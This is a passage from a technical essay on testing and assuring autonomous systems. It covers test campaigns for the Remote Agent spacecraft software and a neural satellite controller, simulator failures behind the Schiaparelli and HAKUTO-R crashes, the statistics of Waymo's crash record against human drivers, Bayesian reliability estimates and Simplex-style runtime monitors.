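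It is less clear how good a result should be before a system moves to the next stage. Engineers traditionally accept a control system if it has enough gain and phase margin, which measure how much stronger or later its reactions could be before it became unstable. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), by specialists in guidance, navigation and control from NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and other organisations, warns that these margins do not hold for systems that adapt in flight. No standard measure has replaced them, so each team must set its own pass mark, preferably before it sees the results.

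### Remote Agent's test campaign

Before Remote Agent flew, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, ruled out testing every path through the software. The team tested scenarios instead. It started with the one it expected to fly and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the flight software. Bernard and colleagues list the tests:

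| Equipment | Ready | Relative speed | Tests | Software releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations, for the planner alone | August 1997 | 35 | 269 | 6 |
| Low-fidelity testbeds | February to April 1998 | 7 or 1 | More than 300 | 6 |
| Medium-fidelity testbed with the real flight software | November 1998 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| "Hotbench", with spare flight hardware | March 1999 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
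| Deep Space 1's main testbed | April 1999 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The team made over 3,400 runs, counting the repeats for each release, but only 22 used the two most realistic test benches. Ten tests on the Hotbench took four weeks. On the low-fidelity testbeds, the simulated clock could skip ahead and a tool ran the tests overnight without supervision, so the whole batch took about a week. People still had to analyse the results, and that work remained slow. Four engineers did all of this, including building the tools, by working half-time for six months.

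The team expected many results from the cheap testbeds to hold on the expensive ones because Remote Agent used the same interface to the spacecraft on all of them. The range of possible responses was also the same, but the responses were more realistic on the expensive testbeds. This argument is strong for the planner, which takes a starting state and goals, returns a plan, and barely depends on timing. It is much weaker for the executive, whose deadlock depended on exactly when the computer switched tasks.

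A difference in one data file can make a test unrepresentative. On 16 May 1999, the day before the flight, the team ran the planner on the ground under what they believed were flight conditions. In flight, the planner abandoned far more partial plans before it found a complete one. The team later discovered that the spacecraft's navigation file listed different asteroid goals from the file on the ground. The planner had succeeded, but with goals that nobody had tested.

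The Remote Agent team treated danger to the spacecraft separately from mission success. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent, so it could do harm only by sending an improper command or by using too much memory, processor time or communication capacity. The team ran a script that deliberately consumed these resources. To check for improper commands, engineers responsible for each subsystem reviewed the output of the normal scenarios, and a program checked that output against the flight rules.

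### Testing a planner at its boundaries

The Remote Agent planner had billions of possible inputs. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) ask how testers could even measure what share of those inputs a set of tests had covered.

Every test of Remote Agent's planner assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, so ten times as many tests with the same limit would not have exposed the failures that longer turns caused. Deep Space 1's attitude-control software could predict how long a turn would take, but Remote Agent did not run with the real flight software until November 1998, after the planner's tests had been in use for months. A team in this position should test turns well beyond the longest it expects, until the planner fails, and then find out whether real turns can take that long.

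By the time these problems appeared, the team could not redo the whole test programme for the new two-day scenario. It concentrated on whether the planner could always finish in time if a fault forced Remote Agent to make a new plan. A fault could occur in any of the scenario's 172,800 seconds.

Planner start times one second apart usually produce almost the same plan. Suppose the spacecraft has to photograph asteroids from 14:00. A planner that starts at 12:00 schedules some thrusting first, and one that starts a minute later schedules the same tasks with slightly less thrusting. If it starts after, say, 13:20, there is no longer time to start the engine, so the plan includes no thrusting. The team used its knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 such boundary times by hand, then wrote 88 tests that started at, near or between them.

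This cut the number of tests by a factor of about 2,000, or slightly more than three orders of magnitude. (Bernard and colleagues mistakenly say four.) The 88 tests uncovered two new bugs. They also indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times, or about 14 minutes in total over the two days, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

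Reinholtz and Patel (2008), in *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration*, explain why such boundaries deserve attention. If a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, and both outputs are correct, those in between are probably correct too. This inference fails near a boundary, where a small change can produce a radically different plan. The unusual plan also puts the rest of the system in conditions it rarely encounters. The method relies on people to find the boundaries, so if the Remote Agent team had overlooked one, its estimate of 0.5% could have been too low.

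### A learned controller on a small satellite

Hobbs and colleagues followed a similar sequence with a neural network that decides where a small satellite should point. The satellite's sensor had to track a given direction while staying at least 45° from the Sun. When the Sun came close to that direction, the network had to turn the sensor aside, but only as far as necessary.

The team used a textbook-level simulation to train the network and search for difficult cases. It then ran more detailed simulations, the ten processor tests, and finally the eight hardware tests, which added a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board. The team skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not interpret camera images or other raw sensor data.

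The processor tests exposed both faults that Hobbs and colleagues name. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software was calculating the pointing commands incorrectly. The team could correct both on the ground, where retesting was much easier than in orbit.

The team reports no faults from the eight hardware tests. The earlier stages may have removed the important faults, or eight tests may have been too few to find those that remained. The team also did not test with broken sensors or motors, so the results are weak evidence about how the network would handle damaged equipment.

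In orbit, the network kept the satellite's sensor away from the Sun. The satellite's attitude was usually within 5° of the simulated one and differed most while it settled after big turns. But the team produced the published comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know those conditions precisely in advance, and that preflight tests are useful mainly for showing trends and expected limits.

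Rerunning the simulations in this way is a fair check of the physics because it tests whether the simulator gives the right motion from a known start. It does not count as a successful prediction, which would require the team to publish a range of expected behaviour before launch and the flight to fall within it. Close agreement on one pointing task is also limited evidence about other manoeuvres.

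### Choosing scenarios worth running

Combinatorial testing can cover combinations of three or more conditions as well as pairs. For 20 yes/no conditions, covering every combination of three takes 18 tests, compared with eight for every pair. The number of tests grows much faster for quantities with many possible values. The planner fault that the pairwise tests missed depended on three such quantities. If each had ten settings, 100 tests could cover every pair of settings but only a tenth of the 1,000 combinations of all three.

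Continuous quantities such as speed need another approach, because no list of settings can include every value. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a tool for simulated driving tests, combines combinatorial testing with low-dispersion sequences, which spread test points so that no large region of possible values stays empty. This is better than random sampling, which leaves gaps and clusters, but it can still miss a fault that occurs only between test points.

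A hard scenario must also be possible to pass. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe tests in which another car cuts in so suddenly that no vehicle could avoid it, so testers learn nothing about the software from a failure. A test is too easy if, for example, the car can pass a green light without changing speed, because careful and reckless driving would then give the same result. They recommend tests that the vehicle can pass within its physical limits, but only by adapting its behaviour.

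Adaptive stress testing searches for failures automatically. A program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and receives a high score for causing a failure. It loses points for using unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most plausible ways the system could fail.

Suppose the program finds two ways to make the shuttle hit someone. In the first, the sensor misses the person five times in a row, with a 1 in 10 chance each time, for a probability of 1 in 100,000. In the second, the sensor misses the person once and the person makes a sudden movement that has a 1 in 1,000 chance, for a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program ranks the second higher because it is more likely, and engineers should fix it first for the same reason.

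*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to software that predicts an airliner's path from its route and the weather. The technique found more failures than the baseline methods, and those failures were more likely to occur. Hobbs and colleagues also used it on their satellite controller. But this kind of search does not show how often a system will fail overall, because it deliberately ignores ordinary conditions. If it finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed them.

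### Estimating very rare failures

To estimate how often a system fails, a team can run random scenarios that occur as often in the simulator as they would in reality, and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is *p* and the team makes *N* runs, the typical relative error is:

relative error ≈ √((1 − *p*) / (*pN*))

For a failure that happens once in a million runs, *p* is 0.000001. A relative error of 10% then requires *N* to be about 100 million. The team would expect about 100 failures, give or take 10. At one run per second, a single computer would need more than three years, and the team would have to start again after a significant change to the software.

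Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting the estimated failure rate for that change. Suppose the shuttle fails to see a person only when its camera is dirty, the sun is low and the person wears dark clothes. Each condition has a 1 in 100 chance, and the three are independent, so all three occur together once in a million trips. If the team raises each chance to 1 in 2 in the simulator, the shuttle fails in one run out of eight.

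Each failure must count for less because the simulator made it more likely. Its weight is the real probability divided by the simulated one, which is (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³, or 0.000008. One eighth of the simulated runs fail, and multiplying that fraction by the weight gives the correct failure probability of one in a million. The relative error falls to 10% after only 700 runs.

This works so well because the team already knew what caused the failure. Suppose a jammed brake valve also causes a failure once in a million trips, and the team did not make it more common in the simulation. It would almost certainly never occur in 700 runs. The team would report about one failure in a million trips when the true rate is two, and its calculated error would still be 10%. Adaptive stress testing can help by finding dangerous conditions before the team decides which ones to make more common.

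Another method, splitting, needs less advance knowledge of what causes failures. The simulator runs until some shuttles come within, say, five metres of a person. It copies those situations and continues from them with fresh random events, then repeats the process at four metres, three metres and so on. If a tenth of the runs reach each new level, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating that probability with a 10% error takes about 32,000 shorter runs. Splitting is less useful when a failure gives no warning, as when a shuttle appears to drive normally until its software crashes.

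All these error figures cover only random sampling error. A simulator that overstates tire grip on wet roads can still produce a probability estimate that is very precise but wrong.

### When to believe a simulator

ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 partly because its designers' simulations had left out the motion it encountered. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. The lander then briefly rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent* explains that the guidance computer kept the wrong reading after the lander had steadied, and calculated that the lander was nearly upside down.

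In simplified form, the Schiaparelli lander calculated its altitude by multiplying the distance measured by its radar by the cosine of its estimated tilt. If the radar reads 3 km and the estimated tilt is 160°, the result is −2.8 km. A similar calculation put Schiaparelli below the ground. It released its parachute, switched off its thrusters too early and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

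West East Space reproduces the inquiry's main findings, which include models that predicted much gentler parachute motion than the lander experienced, and poor handling of the overloaded instrument. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* adds that the random simulation runs included no worst cases. Since nobody expected the instrument to exceed its range, there was no firm requirement for what the software should do if that happened. More runs of the same simulations would have increased the team's confidence but not its chance of finding the problem.

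BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports the inquiry's view that, even without a better parachute model, the lander could have landed safely with other checks in place. One such check could have rejected a negative altitude while the lander was still descending under its parachute.

But a plausibility check can cause a crash. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km. Its radar measured the change correctly, but the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the radar from then on. The lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km up. It continued its slow descent until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

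The company had run many landing simulations, but it had moved the landing site after the lander's main design review, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach. This could happen even if the simulator modeled the lander correctly. A new route would create the same problem for the shuttle, even if the vehicle and its software stayed the same.

Before relying on a simulator, a team should check each part of it separately against measurements, because errors in different parts can cancel out. If the simulated sensors detect people too late but the simulated brakes are too strong, the simulated shuttle may still stop in the right place. The team should also write down its predictions and the acceptable errors before collecting new data. For instance, it could predict the distance at which the shuttle's sensors will detect a dummy in the rain, then measure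 that distance on a track. Finally, it should vary uncertain quantities well beyond their expected values. If the shuttle becomes unsafe when the road is slightly more slippery than assumed, the team needs to measure how slippery the road is before running more simulations.

Simulators that learn from recorded journeys make these checks harder. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, is a neural network that generates driving video for several cameras at once. Such a network can produce varied streets and weather without anyone modelling each object by hand. But the video can look realistic even when the physics is wrong, and the training data contains the fewest examples of the rare situations that matter most for safety. If the same recordings trained both the simulator and the driving software, both may lack the same kinds of event. Engineers should therefore test a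 learned simulator on journeys that were not used to train either one, and check whether other road users respond realistically when the vehicle does something different from the recording.

### Do driverless cars lack a coverage criterion?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that nobody can tell when driverless cars have been tested enough in simulation. Testers of conventional software can measure how many lines or branches of the code their tests have exercised, but he says driverless cars have no comparable criterion. Tests would have to cover many road layouts and, for each one, many arrangements of traffic, speeds and weather.

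Sifakis considers the number of simulated miles technically worthless unless a company explains how those miles correspond to real ones. In an interview with 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, he dismissed a claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident and said that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He suggests checking about 15 driving manoeuvres separately and then checking their combinations, which is harder because even two different manoeuvres in sequence can occur in 210 ways. Sifakis has an interest in this solution because he advises CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is starting a project along these lines, but his criticism of mileage does not depend on that solution.

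Coverage criteria for driverless cars already exist, but they only measure how much of a list or range that somebody chose has been tested. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists three, which measure how many scenarios, situations or requirements the tests have covered. Majumdar and colleagues use another, the spread of test points. These criteria can reveal obvious gaps, such as never having tested a shuttle at a roundabout in the rain. But Schiaparelli's simulations could have covered their whole range and still missed the fatal rotation.

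Testers can also measure coverage inside a neural network by counting how many of its units become active during the tests, but Zheng and colleagues report that such counts give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Unlike a branch in ordinary code, which usually handles a condition that a programmer can name, a unit has no known connection to a particular hazard.

Sifakis has also worked on a partial answer. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculate the most difficult cases that a vehicle should be able to handle and test those. If the vehicle passes, they infer that it can handle easier versions too, which greatly reduces the number of tests. For example, a car that can safely join a road when another car is 30 metres away should also manage at 40 metres.

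A 2025 study by Li and colleagues shows that an autopilot can pass a difficult test and still have a safety failure in an easier one. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four with conventional modular designs and four in which a neural network does most of the driving. All four neural autopilots failed in this way, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenarios. Apollo was the only modular autopilot that did, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

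Braking tests revealed another inconsistency in seven of the eight autopilots. If a car brakes at a constant rate, its remaining stopping distance depends only on its current speed, so one test from a high speed also covers every lower speed. With these autopilots, the distance also depended on the speed at which braking began. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun at 30. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore did not guarantee one from the lower speed.

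These results support Sifakis's warning about testing only the worst cases. The study covered only open autopilots, so it does not show how common the problem is in commercial robotaxis. The failure percentages are not accident rates, since the tests concentrate on difficult traffic. The results do suggest that developers should build autopilots that behave consistently enough for one test to support conclusions about others, as Li and colleagues recommend.

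Random testing can estimate safety without any of these assumptions. If a simulator samples situations as often as they occur in reality and reproduces them accurately, 100 million runs can estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate, even for a very inconsistent autopilot. Sifakis's statement that there is no scientific basis for a safety claim without a coverage criterion is therefore too strong. But the simulator's two conditions are hard to meet, and a company that publishes only its simulated mileage has not shown that it meets either. Testing on real roads avoids the simulator's errors but accumulates miles far more slowly.

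## Estimating failure rates from operating experience

Road miles and flight hours accumulate slowly, so a team needs to know how much safety a given amount of experience can demonstrate. That depends mainly on how rare the failure is. The robotaxi company Waymo has driven far enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but not far enough to show whether they have fewer fatal crashes.

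### What a record without failures proves

Suppose the shuttle has the same small probability *p* of failing in every kilometre, and one kilometre has no influence on the next. The probability that it drives *n* kilometres without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

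After one million failure-free kilometres, the upper limit on the failure rate is three failures per million kilometres. The shuttle may be much safer than that, but this record is too short to establish it. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two would raise it to 6.3/*n*.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle fails at most three times per million km | 1 million km | 2.7 years for ten shuttles driving 100 km a day each |
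| A car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| A system fails at most once per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years for one system |

The second row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which used the 2013 death rate on US roads as its benchmark. The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. A fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of this size to within 20%. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. The benchmark also changes over time, and by 2013 the US rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

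Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to bring the upper limit on the injury rate down to the human rate. The shuttle's million kilometres (about 0.6 million miles) fall short of that, so its upper limit is about six times the human injury rate and 440 times the human death rate.

The third row is a target aircraft designers use for failures that could destroy an airliner. Even 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years to demonstrate it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a 1990s debate about such requirements in civil aviation. The debate led to the same conclusion as Kalra and Paddock's, that confidence has to come partly from something other than safe operation.

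### When the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the system and its operating conditions do not change. If the shuttle's developers install new driving software after 600,000 km, only the last 400,000 km count directly towards the new version, and the limit on its failure rate is 7.5 failures per million kilometres. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise restricts a reliability claim based on testing to the software version tested. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation when a simple, stable safety subsystem catches most of the main software's mistakes.

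The assumption of independence is easier to overlook. Ten shuttles that together cover 1,000 km a day on one route need 1,000 days to drive a million kilometres. If a failure depends on something that affects the whole route for a day, such as an unusual sun angle, the team has 1,000 independent observations, not a million. It can then conclude only that such failures occur on at most 0.3% of days, or about one day a year.

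A very long clean record can even become less convincing to someone who doubts that the tests are independent, because it could be one long lucky streak. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models this doubt and finds that it eventually undermines confidence if no failures occur. In the same models, occasional failures can let confidence grow again, probably because they help show whether failures come in clusters.

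### Building a comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, compares its cars with human drivers on its safety page and explains the method there. Deaths matter most but are rare, and the more common scrapes reveal little about danger, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone, crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, and crashes that set off an airbag.

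A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the rate of 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost 80% worse.

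The human benchmark must also come from roads like those the automated system drives on. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The company calculates it from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and weights each area by its share of Waymo's miles. For example, if human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and Waymo drove 80% of its miles in the centre, the benchmark would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 per million miles.

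The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, also requires robotaxi companies to report crashes that many people would never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Finally, the comparison needs a confidence interval, because a low crash count could be due to chance. The interval's width depends almost entirely on the number of robotaxi crashes, since human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities.

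### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from the company's published percentages and differences. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
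|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these large differences. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, which is the most debatable adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The counts include every crash regardless of fault. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than expected, and these make up almost half of all its injury crashes. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

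An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures for June 2026 are 93% and 96%. Almost four-fifths of the miles behind these newer figures came after that paper, so the agreement suggests the early results were not due to chance.

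### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, adjusted for crashes that human drivers don't report. Its researchers removed robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported, instead of raising the human crash rate. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

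IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is based on reports that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred with the automation off. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 crashes likely to be reportable. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these, including 64 with no human driver.

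Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is the 68% reduction quoted in the press. The 95% interval for that reduction, based on Waymo's 64 crashes, is roughly 60% to 76% if the researchers classified every crash correctly.

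The conclusion would hold even if the researchers had overlooked many crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so they would have had to miss another 139 for the rates to be equal. The method also probably favours human drivers, because it counts every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, whereas many people fail to report crashes that they should.

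The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, based on a small sample.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, which differs from the figure Teoh and colleagues found. The difference is probably partly because the two figures cover different outcomes and years, and partly because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars spend most of their time, while Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage. The size of the advantage in any one city is therefore less certain than its direction.

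The study does not include other robotaxi companies' crash rates because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash reports by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

### Objections to the record

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it does not list fatal crashes separately.

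Showing that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers may take fewer miles than RAND's estimate of 11 billion, which assumes only a 20% improvement. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the benchmark, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it was safer. In the meantime, the company cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes caused by human mistakes, but the simulations don't cover new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

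Critics also object that Waymo chooses where it drives. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its use of pre-mapped urban roads. Matching the benchmark to the areas where Waymo drives answers this objection for those areas, but the result does not cover snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities, or freeways, where the company has limited mileage. The match is also imperfect because Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night.

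The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a system can beat it without being safer than a careful driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo's vehicles with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars. The newer-car group still included drunk drivers. Whether beating the average driver is safe enough is a question for the approval process.

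Software changes are a more serious problem, since the published record combines many releases. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data would make each result less certain, and that it assesses every release before use. But a new release could be worse than earlier ones without much effect on the average. Waymo's total mileage grew from about 220 million at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June, or roughly 4 million miles a week. By the 3/*n* rule, a release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which would take three and a half weeks even if the whole fleet switched at once. The fleet record is therefore better evidence about Waymo's process for approving software than about the latest version.

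The data come from Waymo, although the law requires it to report crashes and NHTSA can investigate omissions. Waymo also publishes the files that other researchers need to repeat its analysis. The IIHS study is an independent check on the method, but it relies on the same crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Waymo would have had to overstate that mileage more than threefold to erase the difference the researchers found. A smaller weakness is that the count of serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo lists the severity as unknown when it cannot obtain a report in time.

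Empty cars could also lower the number of injuries, because they have no occupants to hurt. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo, though the article misstates some of the study's other figures. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

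Crash counts miss some harms. A robotaxi can delay an ambulance or pass a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing hit its car. Crash rates per mile also ignore any extra driving that robotaxis create. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's service increases the total number of injury crashes if fewer than 18% of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. Waymo argues instead that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its benefit, which is the wrong test. A replacement share below 18% is unlikely for a taxi service, but it depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

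### Using evidence from before the first mile

The 3/*n* limit does not use any evidence from before operation began, including proofs, track tests and simulations of rare events. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as experience accumulates. However, nobody can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on it.

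In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the team states only a few beliefs that it can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers are 90% confident that their car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, and they want to be 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate.

CBI places the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human rate, because failures would soon expose a much more dangerous car. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. To raise the odds that far, a clean record must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely from the good car as from the bad one. After 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of a clean record and the bad car has a 47% chance, which gives the required ratio.

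That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles, so CBI can also require more testing than the simple formula. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, and 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than people is a strong claim to make before it has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems turned out to be sound.

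Assessors can also use CBI to apply evidence from one software version or city to another. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the team is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the team needs no more miles. If the team is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version drove.

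The method still needs detailed records. A monitor that decides when the shuttle should brake can fail by braking when nobody is there or by not braking for a person. A log with four errors in 50,000 decisions is much less useful if it omits which kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts who classify the errors have to reconstruct what would have happened if the shuttle had not braked.

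Whatever prior a company chooses, it has to start operating with some uncertainty. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which the company deploys in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to limit the risk at each stage. For example, it might run a few shuttles for a month, then use their record to determine how many more it could add.

### Missions that happen once

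Fleet statistics work because many similar vehicles repeat similar journeys. A planetary probe may fly only once, with software, hardware and a destination that no other mission shares. Remote Agent had one failure, the deadlock, in 35 hours of flight. The corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is one failure every seven hours, which would be useless for planning a mission of several years.

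Landings provide even less data, because each mission usually includes only one. To show with 95% confidence that a lander fails less than 1% of the time, engineers would need 299 successful landings in a row by the same design in comparable conditions. Combining the records of different landers would not solve the problem, because Schiaparelli's parachute motion and the crater rim that contributed to HAKUTO-R's crash were specific to their vehicles and routes.

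Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) helps little here because there is so little operating experience to use. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a lander's chance of failure is at most 1%, and want to claim that it is at most 10%. Under CBI, one successful landing raises their confidence in that claim from 90% to only 90.8%, and they would need eight successful landings to reach 95%. Engineers can still collect statistics on parts that many missions share, such as switches, processors and reused flight software. But nearly all the confidence in the mission as a whole has to come from analysis and testing before launch.

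## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

When analysis and testing before release leave doubts about a controller, engineers can restrict what it does in operation. With runtime assurance, software checks each command before the vehicle carries it out, and alters or replaces any command that would break a safety limit. The controller can then be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, as long as the simpler software around it works.

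### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance, called Simplex, has four parts. In the shuttle, they could look like this:

| Part | In the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Untrusted primary controller | Driving software that includes neural networks |
| Monitor | Calculates whether the shuttle could still stop in time after the next command |
| Switching rule | Passes the command on if it could, and otherwise gives control to the fallback |
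| Trusted fallback | Brakes at a fixed rate without changing lane |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the switching rule as a test of each command before the vehicle carries it out. The monitor predicts the position and speed that would result from the command, then checks whether the fallback could still prevent an accident from there. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The fallback can still prevent an accident at that point because the monitor made the same check one step earlier and found that the fallback would work.

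The monitor has to predict the vehicle's motion because an accident can become unavoidable before the vehicle breaks any limit. If a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph, no command can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the vehicle is within its limits, from the smaller set of safe states, from which the fallback controller can keep it within those limits indefinitely.

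For a simple vehicle, a formula can define the safe states in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step, but the simulation needs more onboard computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

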